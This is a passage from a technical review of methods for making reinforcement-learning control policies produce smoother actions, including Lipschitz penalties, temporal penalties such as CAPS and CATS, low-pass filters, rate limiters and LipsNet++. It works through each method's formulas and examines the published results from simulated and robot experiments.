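With a fixed σ, the neighbourhood is the same size whether the system is moving quickly or barely at all. Kobayashi's *L2C2* (2022), short for locally Lipschitz continuous constraint, scales it to the distance between the current state s and the next state s′:

$$\tilde s = s+\epsilon\odot(s'-s), \qquad \epsilon_i\sim U(-1,1), \qquad L=\frac{\lambda}{\max_i|\epsilon_i|+\nu}\;D\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s),\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,\tilde s)\big).$$

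The symbol ⊙ means that each component of the state change has its own random multiplier. The comparison point s̃ therefore lies in a box centred on s, with s′ at one corner. D measures the difference between the two action distributions, and the fraction gives more weight to closer points. A similar term smooths the critic.

*L2C2* reports returns equal to or better than those of conventional methods in four noisy simulations. But in a June 2026 redesign, Kobayashi and Yamanaka find that the original policy penalty smooths the policy very little, and they suspect that the earlier good results came from smoothing the critic. They identify three faults.

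The first is the weighting, which stays near its minimum when a state has many components because at least one of the random numbers ε_i is almost always close to ±1. With 30 components, the largest |ε_i| exceeds 0.9 in 96% of draws. At the original settings, where the maximum weight is 100 times the minimum, those draws receive a weight at most about 11% above the minimum. The redesign raises the largest |ε_i| to a power that grows with the number of components. Its approximate formula is meant to give an average weight of ten times the minimum, but exact integration gives about four times.

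The second fault is the choice of D. The original Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, so it levels off when two distributions are far apart. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation and means m apart,

$$D_{\text{Hellinger}}=1-e^{-m^2/8\sigma^2}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

As m grows from 2σ to 8σ, the slope of the Hellinger term falls by a factor of about 450, so the penalty hardly acts on the largest differences. Over the same range, the slope of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another, becomes four times as large. Kobayashi and Yamanaka sample a single action a, compute the ratio r = π(a|s)/π(a|s̃), and estimate the KL divergence as r − 1 − ln r, which is never negative.

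The third fault is averaging. A Lipschitz constant depends on the worst pair of inputs, but the mean gives every pair in a training batch the same importance. The redesign uses

$$L_{\text{batch}}=T\,\ln\sum_i e^{L_i/T},$$

where T is the average of the losses L_i. A pair with a loss of 5T then has e⁴, or about 55, times as much influence as a pair with a loss of T.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the redesign on three simulated tasks with two algorithms and 20 random seeds, adding noise to the observations. The redesign made the policies smoother in all six combinations of task and algorithm and raised the return in five. Adding any one of the changes to the original method did not help much. When they removed the changes one at a time, the new weights mattered least.

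They also trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to follow velocity commands, and ran the same sequence of six commands ten times. With the redesigned penalty, the real robot's joints moved more smoothly and did less mechanical work. Its tracking error was larger than that of a policy without the penalty partway through training, but the two were close by the end. In a harder demonstration with no pauses and twice the sideways speed, the robot fell without the penalty but kept its balance with it. The ten trials appear to come from one trained policy per method, so they give little information about how much results vary between training runs.

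### The worst nearby state

A random perturbation spends most of its length in directions that hardly affect the action. If 30 inputs each have an independent error of size σ and there is one output, the worst perturbation of the same total length changes the action about √30, or 5.5, times as much as a typical random one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, penalise the worst case in a ball of radius ε around each visited state. For a policy that outputs a single action, the penalty is

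$$L=\mathbb E_s\;\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\epsilon}\;\|\mu(s)-\mu(\tilde s)\|^2.$$

The method, called SR²L, replaces the squared distance with the average of the KL divergences in both directions when the policy outputs a distribution. When the policy is nearly linear, the penalty is about ε²‖J‖², so it penalizes the single steepest direction.

At each policy update, the training program must search for the worst point by repeated gradient steps. The search can fail near a sharp threshold, because the policy may be almost flat on either side, where the gradients don't help locate the threshold.

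Shen and colleagues favour smooth policies because, they argue, physical systems usually change smoothly. Foot contacts are an exception, as the take-off example showed. Shen and colleagues report faster learning and better robustness to measurement errors but, as Mysore and colleagues point out, do not measure whether the actions became smoother.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a related penalty for PPO and two other algorithms. The penalty made the agents much more robust to strong attacks and, in several environments, raised the return even without an attack. Simply training on attacked observations, a common method for image classifiers, was ineffective on many of the tasks.

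### Penalising changes of direction

Lee and colleagues developed Grad-CAPS in 2024 to penalise zigzags more than steady ramps. It compares each change in action with the one before. If Δa_t = a_t − a_{t−1}, the basic loss is

$$L=\|\Delta a_{t+1}-\Delta a_t\|=\|a_{t+1}-2a_t+a_{t-1}\|.$$

A policy can also reduce this loss by making all its actions change less, which brings back the over-smoothing the method is meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues therefore divide by the net change over the two steps.

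| Two successive changes | Total change, as in CAPS | Basic Grad-CAPS loss | Loss divided by net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15, −10 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| +3, −2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| +15, +10 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| +3, +2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

After the division, the loss is 25 times as large for the zigzags as for the steady movements, whatever their size. But the net change of a zigzag can be close to zero, which would make the loss enormous. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues multiply by tanh(1/|δ|) instead of dividing, where δ is the net change. For a single action between −1 and 1, that factor lies between 0.46 and 1, so the published formula hardly normalises the loss. Kwak and Hwang later divided by tanh(δ) plus a small constant. At a net change of 0.2, their version multiplies the basic loss by about 5, while the original leaves it almost unchanged.

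On the moving-target tasks described earlier, CAPS tracked worse than an agent with no penalty. Grad-CAPS outperformed both on the cosine wave, with an average reward of −14.2, and matched the unpenalised agent on the square wave. Its actions on the cosine wave changed by 0.17 per step, compared with 0.09 for CAPS, but following the target required some of that movement.

### States with a common predecessor

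A random perturbation can produce a physically impossible state, such as a foot below the ground. Kwak and Hwang avoid this by comparing only states that the simulator actually reached. In ASAP (2026), two states count as similar if they can both follow the same previous state. The ideal loss is the squared distance between the action at s_t and the average action over all the states that could have followed s_{t−1}:

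$$L=\big\|\mu(s_t)-\mathbb E[\mu(\tilde s_t)\,|\,s_{t-1}]\big\|^2.$$

A training run usually visits each state only once, so the average is unknown. Kwak and Hwang add a second output p to the policy network, which predicts the next action from the previous state. They then use two losses:

$$L_S=\|\mu(s_t)-\text{fixed}[p(s_{t-1})]\|^2, \qquad L_P=\|p(s_{t-1})-\text{fixed}[\mu(s_t)]\|^2.$$

"Fixed" means the training program does not differentiate the bracketed quantity. The first loss pulls the policy towards the prediction, and the second trains the prediction. ASAP also includes the Grad-CAPS term, so it has three weights to set.

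Kwak and Hwang prove that states reached from the same previous state are within a bounded distance of each other if the system's random disturbances are bounded. The proof holds the previous action fixed, but the predictor receives only the previous state. During training the policy tries different actions, so the prediction averages over states that may be further apart than the bound allows.

Over six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43% with PPO and 28% with SAC. With PPO on Hopper, the score fell by 89.5%, but the return also dropped, from 2902 to 2691. In a more realistic simulator, a robot arm's average distance from its target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. On a cube-lifting task, the spread in returns roughly doubled, and Kwak and Hwang suspect the penalty restricted exploration in some training runs.

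### Penalising the gradient itself

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, avoid choosing a second input by penalising a derivative. Their method, LCP, starts from a limit K on how fast the logarithm of an action's probability can change with the state. Finding the maximum over all states is intractable, so they average over states and actions from training runs and turn the limit into a penalty:

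$$\max_{s,a}\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\|^2\le K^2 \quad\longrightarrow\quad L=\lambda\,\mathbb E_{s,a}\,\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\|^2.$$

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation σ_a, this penalty is a Jacobian penalty. Write the sampled action as a = μ(s) + σ_a z, where z has independent standard normal components. Then

$$\log\pi(a|s)=-\frac{\|a-\mu(s)\|^2}{2\sigma_a^2}+\text{const}, \qquad \nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)=\frac{J^{\mathsf T}(a-\mu(s))}{\sigma_a^2}=\frac{J^{\mathsf T}z}{\sigma_a}.$$

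The average of ‖Jᵀz‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J, so

$$\mathbb E_a\,\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\|^2=\frac{\|J(s)\|_F^2}{\sigma_a^2}.$$

A Gaussian can produce actions arbitrarily far from its mean, so the original maximum is infinite unless the policy is constant, and averaging is necessary as well as convenient. The penalty also depends on how much the policy explores. Halving σ_a quadruples the penalty, and if training can adjust σ_a, it can reduce the penalty by making the actions more random, without making the mean any flatter.

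*PPF* (2025) removes this dependence in humanoid walking by penalising ‖∇_s μ(s)‖², where μ(s) is the mean action, because the robot uses only the mean action after training. *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid controller, still uses the log-probability version of the penalty with PPO.

Chen and colleagues report that LCP can replace smoothness rewards and low-pass filters, and that the policies worked on several real humanoid robots without further training. The method takes only a few lines of code, but training requires differentiating a gradient, which takes extra time and a lot of GPU memory.

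A gradient penalty can also be tiny near a sharp transition that a finite perturbation would reveal. At 5 cm from the centre line, the steep steering function tanh(100x) has a slope of only 0.018. But sensor error with a standard deviation of 5 cm puts the measured position across the line 16% of the time, which reverses the action. The average squared change in the action is about 0.6, while the squared slope is 0.0003. The gradient penalty acts strongly only when training samples fall within a centimetre or two of the line. Kobayashi and Yamanaka blame this narrow focus for the jitter they saw when they tested LCP on a double pendulum with noisy observations.

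### Limits that depend on direction

*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (March 2026) derives a different limit for each direction from the stiffness the designer wants. The policy outputs target joint positions αa, and a simple low-level controller pulls the joints towards them with stiffness K_p. If someone moves a joint slightly, the torque resisting the movement depends on both the low-level controller and the policy's own reaction:

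$$K_{\text{eq}}=K_p\,(I-\alpha J).$$

A flat policy has J = 0 and leaves the robot with its full stiffness K_p. To make the robot softer, the policy has to move its target along with the push, which requires a minimum sensitivity. For example, with one joint, K_p = 100 and α = 0.25, keeping the stiffness between −50 and 50 requires J between 2 and 6. An ordinary smoothness penalty would push J towards zero and make this robot stiffer.

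With a stiffness limit K_max = LLᵀ, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{stiff}}=\mathbb E\Big[\max\big(0,\ \|L^{-1}K_p(I-\alpha J)\|-1\big)^2\Big].$$

The penalty is zero while the policy stays within the limit. For a single joint, this formula limits the stiffness to the square root of K_max, so the limit's physical meaning depends on the units. The measured stiffness also did not match the specification closely. In simulation, a hand with a specified limit of 200 N/m had a stiffness of about 400 N/m.

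The hardware results are more encouraging. When researchers dropped a 2.5 kg weight tied to the hand of a Unitree G1 humanoid, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the baseline. As the robot stepped on and off a foam pad, its body's typical rotation rate was about half the baseline's. However, the baseline had no penalty on action jitter and only a tenth of the usual reward penalties on joint speed, acceleration and torque. The hardware tests also left out the ordinary LCP, so they don't show whether direction-dependent limits were necessary.

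### What successive states alone can do

Researchers had generally assumed that comparing successive states could not protect a policy against noise, because it ignores every direction except the path of motion. In October 2026, Ahn and colleagues challenged this assumption with CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness). CATS uses only the squared temporal term of CAPS:

$$L_T=\mathbb E\,\|\mu(s)-\mu(s')\|^2.$$

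Their proof concerns pairs of states that can lead to the same next state. For a given s′, draw two predecessors u and v independently from the states that lead to it, and define

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\mathbb E_{s'}\,\mathbb E_{u,v|s'}\,\|\mu(u)-\mu(v)\|^2.$$

Let m be the average action over the predecessors of s′. The average squared distance from any point is the spread around the mean plus the squared distance from the mean to that point:

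$$\mathbb E_u\|\mu(u)-\mu(s')\|^2=\mathbb E_u\|\mu(u)-m\|^2+\|m-\mu(s')\|^2.$$

For two independent draws, the average squared difference is twice the spread around the mean, so 𝔼‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² = 2𝔼‖μ(u) − m‖². Substituting this and averaging over s′ gives

$$L_{\text{pair}}=2L_T-2\,\mathbb E_{s'}\|m-\mu(s')\|^2\le 2L_T.$$

For example, suppose two equally likely predecessors have actions +1 and −1, and the next state's action is 0. Then L_T is 1. The two draws are different states half the time, and their squared difference is then 4, so L_pair is 2, which equals the bound. Moving both actions towards 0 also moves them towards each other.

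The conditional average has the smallest mean squared error of any prediction of the next action from the previous state. The ideal ASAP loss is the error of that prediction, and L_T is the error of predicting that the previous action will repeat. A low L_T therefore also guarantees an average ASAP loss at least as low, without needing a predictor.

The proof does not cover every pair of nearby states. If each next state has only one possible predecessor, u and v are always the same, so the bound constrains nothing. The next states of different predecessors can overlap only through randomness in the system or in the policy's exploration. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the spatial effect may weaken when there is little overlap. When they added noise to the next states in the penalty on two tasks, the policies became less sensitive to input errors but performed worse.

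CATS also increases the penalty gradually. After k of K training steps, the loss is the usual one plus (k/K)λL_T, so the policy can first find rewarding behaviour and then smooth it. Ahn and colleagues compared this with constant weights of λ/2 and λ on three tasks with two algorithms. The gradual increase gave a higher return than both constant weights in five of the six cases. With SAC on Ant, the return was 4251 with the gradual increase, 3129 with λ/2 and 2572 with λ. But the policy trained with a constant λ was smoother, with a score of 0.29 against 0.56.

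### CATS against the other penalties

Ahn and colleagues trained policies for five simulated tasks (Ant, Hopper, LunarLander, Pendulum and Walker) with PPO and SAC, ten times each. They compared CATS with four other penalties and LipsNet++. The table shows the average change in smoothness score over the ten combinations of task and algorithm, and how often the average return fell below that of the unpenalised policy.

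| Method | Average change in smoothness score | Combinations with a lower return |
|---|---|---|
| CATS | −63% | 0 of 10 |
| ASAP | −38% | 4 of 10 |
| LipsNet++ | −29% | 6 of 10 |
| Grad-CAPS | −28% | 4 of 10 |
| CAPS | −26% | 5 of 10 |
| L2C2 (original) | +3% | 6 of 10 |

Some of the falls in return were tiny, and many of the differences are within the uncertainty. With PPO on Hopper, for example, CATS had a return of 3002 ± 488, compared with 2658 ± 685 for the unpenalised policy. The evidence that CATS makes actions much smoother is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises the return.

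The comparison also favours CATS. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for these tasks, choosing the smoothest setting with an acceptable return. For the other penalties, they used settings collected for the ASAP study. Kwak and Hwang developed ASAP and also co-wrote the CATS paper, so they had no obvious reason to handicap ASAP, but ASAP and the other penalties might have done better with the same tuning. The comparison did not include the redesigned L2C2.

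CATS has a smaller advantage under noise. The next table shows PPO on Walker, with return first and smoothness score second. The noise level is the largest error in each input, as a fraction of that input's normal standard deviation.

| Noise level | No penalty | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3510 / 1.68 | 3626 / 0.51 | 4071 / 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 3706 / 2.00 | 3599 / 0.56 | 3939 / 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 3301 / 2.23 | 3831 / 0.71 | 3588 / 0.69 |
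| 0.3 | 2851 / 2.38 | 3327 / 0.81 | 3384 / 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 1940 / 2.29 | 2553 / 0.85 | 2774 / 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1652 / 2.31 | 2398 / 0.96 | 2427 / 1.12 |

CAPS had a higher return than CATS at a noise level of 0.2 and smoother actions from 0.3 upwards. From no noise to the highest level, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) rose by a factor of 2.7 for CATS and 1.9 for CAPS. One would expect this if the explicit spatial term in CAPS protects against noise in directions that the temporal term misses. On Hopper, CATS was smoother than CAPS at every noise level with both algorithms. At the highest level, its return with PPO was 1743, compared with 1500 for CAPS. In all the noise tests, CATS had a higher return and smoother actions than the unpenalised policy.

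Ahn and colleagues also checked the proof's prediction on recorded episodes by comparing actions at states whose next states were close together. With PPO, the average squared difference fell from 0.384 to 0.006 on Hopper and from 0.535 to 0.038 on Walker. Part of this drop could reflect smaller actions overall. A more direct test added noise to the inputs and measured how much the output changed. CATS policies were about as insensitive to the noise as those from several spatial methods, except with SAC on LunarLander.

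The smoothed policy in the robot-arm test described earlier was trained with CATS. It reached 26 of the 36 targets, while a policy trained with CAPS reached 18. With the tighter 5 cm tolerance, CATS reached 6 and CAPS reached none, although CAPS had the lower smoothness score. In a second task, placing a cube on a table, CAPS succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, CATS in 5 and the unpenalised policy in 4, but ten trials are too few to rank them.

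### Return, training time and tuning

The unstable system from earlier helps explain why mild smoothing often worsens performance only slightly. Lowering its gain from the best value of about 0.37 to 0.30 cuts the typical action change by about a fifth and raises the variance by only 7%. The increase in variance becomes large only as the gain approaches 0.2, the minimum needed to stabilise the system.

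Ahn and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared policies at the same smoothness score on Hopper and Walker. Under moderate smoothing, the temporal term, the spatial term and LipsNet++ gave similar returns. Under strong smoothing, the temporal term preserved much more of the return than the other two, probably because it still lets the policy react sharply in directions that the system rarely moves in. In the stiffness experiments, a humanoid trained with an ordinary Lipschitz penalty became unstable when the limit was reduced below 2.

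In a timing test with PPO on Walker, CATS increased training time by 19.8%, while the five other methods increased it by 28.6% to 83.5%. CATS adds one setting, λ, and the others add one to four. A single setting is easier to tune, but its value still depends on the task.

Settings also do not transfer reliably between algorithms or robots. Kobayashi and Yamanaka had to reduce the LCP weight to 0.00001 for training to work on the double pendulum, and for the four-legged robot they used a tenth of their simulation weights. On Ant, where the reward depends on running speed, increasing the weight of their redesigned penalty steadily lowered the return. These differences are expected because the penalty is traded off against a reward whose scale varies between tasks.

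### No guarantee away from the samples

A low average penalty does not rule out steep responses, even in the states the policy visited during training. If the average of ‖J‖² is 1, the norm can be 10 or more in up to 1% of those states. A controller that acts 50 times a second could meet such a state every two seconds on average. The redesigned L2C2 loss reduces this problem by giving more weight to the worst pairs, and SR²L reduces it by searching near each state. But both add the result to the training loss as a penalty, so training can accept a larger penalty in return for more reward. LCP replaces its constraint with a penalty of fixed weight, which removes the limit K, so the designer never specifies a maximum slope.

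States the policy never visited contribute nothing to the loss. Suppose every training position lies within 0.5 m of the lane's centre, and the policy has a sharp threshold at 0.8 m. No temporal pair crosses the threshold, and a random neighbour drawn with a standard deviation of 0.05 m would have to land at least six standard deviations away to cross it, which almost never happens. The penalty may still make the policy flatter there, because the same weights affect the output everywhere, but training doesn't guarantee it. An engineer who needs to limit how sharply the output changes at every input has to build that limit into the network or calculate a bound for the finished policy.

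## Filters, rate limits and planned action sequences

An engineer can also leave the policy alone and smooth its commands on their way to the motors. A low-pass filter does this by passing slow changes and weakening fast ones. The simplest version, a first-order filter, keeps a fraction β of the last action and takes the rest from the policy's new output v:

$$u(t)=\beta\,u(t-1)+(1-\beta)\,v(t).$$

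With β = 0.8, the filter reduces the variance of independent noise in v to a ninth, and its standard deviation to a third. It shrinks a command that alternates between +1 and −1 at every step to ±1/9. For the threshold steering rule with the car 0.02 m off the line, it reduces the average change between successive actions from 0.90 to 0.18.

Filtering delays the output. When v rises steadily, u lags it by β/(1 − β) steps, which is 4 steps for β = 0.8. With the same β, u takes 11 steps to cover 90% of a sudden jump in v. At 50 steps a second, an emergency braking command would take 0.22 s to reach 90% of its full value.

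Filtering the readings has the same effect as filtering the actions for a linear policy, but not for the threshold rule. With that rule, filtering the readings cuts the share of actions with the wrong sign from 34% to 12%, but every remaining reversal still goes from one steering limit to the other.

### A filter in an unstable loop

Lag matters most when the system runs away by itself. Take the earlier loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), where a gain of k = 1.2 removes any deviation in one step if the sensor is perfect. With the filter between policy and system, and no noise, eliminating u gives

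$$x(t+1)=\big(1.2+\beta-(1-\beta)k\big)\,x(t)-1.2\,\beta\,x(t-1).$$

Solutions are combinations of terms zᵗ, where z satisfies

$$z^2-\big(1.2+\beta-(1-\beta)k\big)z+1.2\,\beta=0.$$

The product of the two roots is 1.2β at every gain, so the larger root has magnitude at least √(1.2β), which is 0.98 for β = 0.8. At k = 1.2, the deviation oscillates with a period of about 14 steps and takes 34 steps to halve. No other gain makes it decay faster. If β exceeds 1/1.2 (about 0.833), the product of the roots is above 1, so the loop is unstable at every gain.

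The table shows the loop with k = 1.2 and a noisy sensor. The last two columns use the same units as the earlier table of gains.

| Fraction kept | Lag in steps | Time for a deviation to halve | Variance of x, divided by noise variance | Typical action change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | gone in one step | 1.44 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 steps | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 34 steps | 3.8 | 0.54 |
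| 0.9 | 9 | grows | – | – |

A mild filter helps here because a gain of 1.2 is too high for a noisy sensor. The heavier filter makes the actions six times as smooth but the control much worse. Lowering the gain to 0.30 without a filter gives slightly smaller action changes (0.49) than the heavier filter and an eighth of its variance (0.47). Even at its best gain, about 0.4, the filter with β = 0.8 leaves a variance of 2.0, compared with 0.44 for the best gain without a filter.

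A Kalman filter avoids the fixed lag by using a model of the system. It predicts the next state from the last estimate and the last action, then corrects the prediction with the new reading. In this loop, the best controller that uses a Kalman filter cancels the whole estimated deviation at each step, so the filter always predicts that the next deviation will be zero. The new estimate is therefore 0.31 times the new reading, and the controller multiplies it by 1.2. This is equivalent to applying the gain of 0.37 found earlier to the new reading, with no memory of past readings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ODE-Based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that Kalman filters work well with Gaussian noise but struggle with other kinds. Particle filters, which track many possible states at once, handle other kinds of noise better but need far more computation.

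### Why filtering can worsen learned control

A policy trained in a simulator with perfect sensors could well end up with the gain of 1.2. If it jitters on the real machine and an engineer then adds the filter, the result is the slow oscillation described above. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* cites an example from Mysore and colleagues, where filtering a finished policy could cause oscillations that never died out.

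Training with the filter in place lets the policy adapt, though not necessarily by becoming smoother. Christmann and colleagues warn that filtering the actions can lead to even larger oscillations in the policy's raw output, because the filter constrains the environment and not the policy. To produce the actions u(t) through a filter with β = 0.8, the policy has to output

$$v(t)=\frac{u(t)-0.8\,u(t-1)}{0.2}=5\,u(t)-4\,u(t-1).$$

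If small alternating actions of ±0.1 earn some reward, the policy can still produce them after filtering by alternating its output between +0.9 and −0.9. Only the limits on that output stop it from undoing the filter completely.

Christmann and colleagues also point out that a filter has memory. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observation and the action together determine what can happen next. But with a filter, the result also depends on the filter's last output. For example, if that output was 0.5, a new command of 0 produces an action of 0.4, but if it was −0.5, the same command produces −0.4. For a first-order filter, adding the last output to the observation solves this and requires only one extra number per action component. Christmann and colleagues consider longer histories, which need larger networks, but they still call filtering effective and common in robotics.

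The flight-control study put a second-order filter between two networks that learned during a simulated flight. The outer network turned the error in the aircraft's angle of attack (the angle between its body and the oncoming air) into a desired pitch rate, and the inner network moved the control surface to achieve it. The filter smoothed the desired pitch rate but delayed slow signals by about 0.07 s. The average change in the inner network's command fell from 0.60 to 0.0024 degrees per step, and the smoothness score fell by a factor of seven.

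The filter also made both networks more sensitive to tracking errors. According to the study, longer exploration during training caused this higher sensitivity, which in turn improved tracking. In tests with aerodynamic coefficients off by up to 30%, the average error was 0.077 degrees with the filter and 0.147 degrees without it. An enlarged plot of the same tests shows oscillations, which the study attributes to the filter's lag.

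These simulations had no sensor noise, so the extra sensitivity did no harm. With a noisy sensor, the networks would pass on more of the noise. The filter smooths only the signal between the networks, so noise in the inner network's pitch-rate reading would still reach its output. The accuracy gain is also uncertain, because changing one training setting by about 2%, without any filter, produced equally small action changes and a lower error, 0.047 degrees.

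### Limits on the rate of change

A rate limiter moves the action towards the policy's output by at most r per step:

$$u(t)=u(t-1)+\text{clip}\big(v(t)-u(t-1),\,-r,\,r\big),$$

where clip cuts its first argument off at −r and r. The limit holds for every input, however unusual the reading or steep the policy, so it gives the motors a guarantee that no training penalty can. Unlike a filter, though, it passes changes smaller than r unaltered.

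A rate limiter also responds differently to chattering than a filter does. With the stationary car 0.02 m right of the line, about 66% of the threshold rule's outputs are +1 and the rest are −1. A filter averages them to about 0.31. A rate limiter with r = 0.1 moves the action by up to 0.1 per step toward the latest output. Because most outputs are +1, the action climbs close to +1 and stays near it, averaging 0.89. The steering hardly jitters, but it is almost as strong as it would be without noise.

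In a feedback loop, a rate limit may be harmless for small deviations and disastrous for large ones. Suppose the unstable system starts at deviation x₀ with the action at zero. The fastest possible correction lowers the action by r at every step, and it can bring the system back only if

$$x_0<r\left(\frac{1}{1.2}+\frac{2}{1.2^2}+\frac{3}{1.2^3}+\cdots\right)=30\,r.$$

With r = 0.1, no policy can recover from a deviation above 3, because the deviation grows too fast for the correction to catch up.

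The flight-control study applies its limit during training, as a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(g-\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here g is a loss based on the latest change in the command, ε is its threshold and η sets how fast the weight adapts. The weight rises while the changes are too large and falls while they are small, so the engineer specifies a permitted change instead of a penalty weight. The thresholds corresponded to changes of 0.01 degrees in the surface command and 0.01 degrees per second in the desired pitch rate. The penalty does not impose a hard limit, and brief peaks above the threshold continued after training.

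It doesn't remove the need for tuning either. The average tracking error was 0.147 degrees with the inner network's η at 0.0044, 0.277 degrees at 0.00448 and 0.047 degrees at 0.0045. At 0.00448, repeated peaks kept raising the weight until the controller became sluggish. All the runs started from the same network weights, so it is unclear how much of this pattern would hold with different ones.

### Oscillation at a fixed rate

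A limit on the rate can bring back bang-bang control one derivative higher. Kim, Shin and Yang (2020), in *Hamilton–Jacobi Deep Q-Learning for Deterministic Continuous-Time Systems with Lipschitz Continuous Controls*, require the action to change no faster than L per second. In continuous time, the best strategy is then to move the action at full speed in the direction that raises the estimated return Q most steeply. With a time h between decisions, the update is

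$$a_{j+1}=a_j+hL\,\frac{\nabla_a Q}{\|\nabla_a Q\|}.$$

Dividing the gradient by its length leaves only its direction, so every step has length hL, even close to the best action. For example, with L = 10 and h = 0.05 s, each step has length 0.5. If the best action is 0.3 and the current action is 0, the action will alternate between 0.5 and 0 indefinitely. A smaller L shrinks the oscillation but slows every response.

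To stop the action oscillating around the peak of Q, Kim and colleagues multiply the step by a factor such as tanh(‖∇ₐQ‖/L), which goes to zero at the peak. Close to the peak, the step is then about h‖∇ₐQ‖. If Q has curvature b there, the step is hb times the remaining distance, so the action settles when hb is below 2. The action could still keep oscillating if the estimate of Q is curved so sharply that hb exceeds 2.

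On a 20-dimensional linear system, the unmodified method produced visible oscillations in the action. Adding the factor removed them and barely changed the state's path, which fits the earlier point that jitter often has little effect on the return. In a swimming task run without the factor, a rate limit of L = 1 gave the lowest reward because the action could not change fast enough. The method learned about equally well with limits of 10 and above, with a slight decline from 20 to 40. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, its actions oscillated less than those of DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm without a rate limit, but DDPG earned a higher reward. Kim and colleagues suspect that fast changes in the action are useful in this task.

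### Penalties on higher derivatives

The penalties in the previous section mostly compare two actions. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, subtract from the reward a penalty on the first, second or third difference of the action sequence:

$$\lambda\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|^2,\qquad \lambda\|a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}\|^2,\qquad \lambda\|a_t-3a_{t-1}+3a_{t-2}-a_{t-3}\|^2.$$

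These correspond to the action's velocity, acceleration and jerk. Ahmed and colleagues add the last three actions to the observation so that the reward depends only on the observation and the current action.

A steady ramp incurs the first penalty at every step but not the other two. The third penalty is also zero for a command that accelerates evenly, such as 0, 1, 3, 6. A higher-order penalty can therefore allow large, fast movements if they begin and end gradually.

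Ahmed and colleagues trained PPO on four simulated tasks with five random seeds. Each cell gives the return, then the standard deviation of the action's jerk (lower is smoother).

| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1052 / 6.81 | 1977 / 8.01 | −6 / 0.158 | 204 / 2.52 |
| First difference | 990 / 2.81 | 1711 / 2.57 | −4 / 0.144 | 102 / 2.22 |
| Second difference | 937 / 1.73 | 1577 / 2.83 | −5 / 0.143 | 185 / 1.50 |
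| Third difference | 725 / 1.44 | 1379 / 1.82 | −5 / 0.097 | 230 / 1.05 |

The third-order penalty gave the smoothest actions on every task. The return fell by about 30% on HalfCheetah and Hopper, although Ahmed and colleagues call the loss in performance modest.

The comparison between orders isn't fair, because all three penalties had the same weight of 0.1. If the actions contain independent jitter with variance s², the expected first-, second- and third-order penalties per component are 2s², 6s² and 20s² times the weight, so the third-order penalty penalised jitter ten times as heavily as the first-order one. It also directly penalises the quantity the experiment used to measure smoothness. A first-order penalty with a larger weight might have matched it, and the falling returns on the two running tasks look like the effect of a stronger penalty.

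In a simulated two-zone building, where the controller set temperature targets and air dampers, smoothing reduced equipment switching by 60%. This matters for a heating system because each start uses extra power and wears the equipment. The energy saving is less certain because Ahmed and colleagues infer it from earlier studies of frequent switching.

The best shape for the penalty depends on what damages the equipment. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) compares a penalty on |Δa| with one on log(1 + |Δa|), where Δa is the change in action. Its reason for the logarithm is that a linear penalty can outweigh the rest of the reward early in training, when the actions are still random. The linear penalty is also the same for a single change of 1 as for ten changes of 0.1, with a total of 1 in both cases. Under the logarithm, the single change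 is penalised by 0.69 and the ten small ones by 0.95 in total, which suits a valve that wears with each adjustment. A squared penalty gives 1 for the single change and only 0.1 for the ten small ones, so it suits a joint that wears with each jolt.

### LipsNet++: a filter in front of the network

A filter inside the policy can learn how much delay to accept for each signal. LipsNet++, by Song and colleagues, places a Fourier filter in front of the network that chooses the action. The filter splits a window of recent observations into frequency components, multiplies each by a weight and converts the result back into observations. The weights form a trainable matrix, so training can keep the frequencies that matter for the task and suppress those that are mostly noise. LipsNet++ also adds a training penalty on the Jacobian of the network that receives the filtered observations.

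The filter reduces dε/dt and the penalty reduces J(o), the two factors in the noise term J(o) dε/dt from the start of this report. If the filter halves the rate at which the noise changes and the penalty halves the Jacobian norm, the worst-case noise term falls to a quarter, while the term for the system's own motion is only halved. Getting the same noise reduction from the penalty alone would also cut the response to motion to a quarter.

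The filter still adds lag when it reduces noise, and training can only determine where that delay occurs. For example, a filter that keeps only the zero-frequency component of eight readings computes their average. It reduces independent noise to 0.35 of its standard deviation and lags 3.5 steps behind a steady movement, which is almost the same tradeoff as a first-order filter with β = 0.8.

Song and colleagues report that LipsNet++ was the most robust to noise and produced the smoothest actions of the methods they compared, in simulation and on real hardware. Ahn and colleagues note that the gradient-based penalty in LipsNet++ adds a lot of computation to training. Their own method produced smoother actions in the comparison described earlier.

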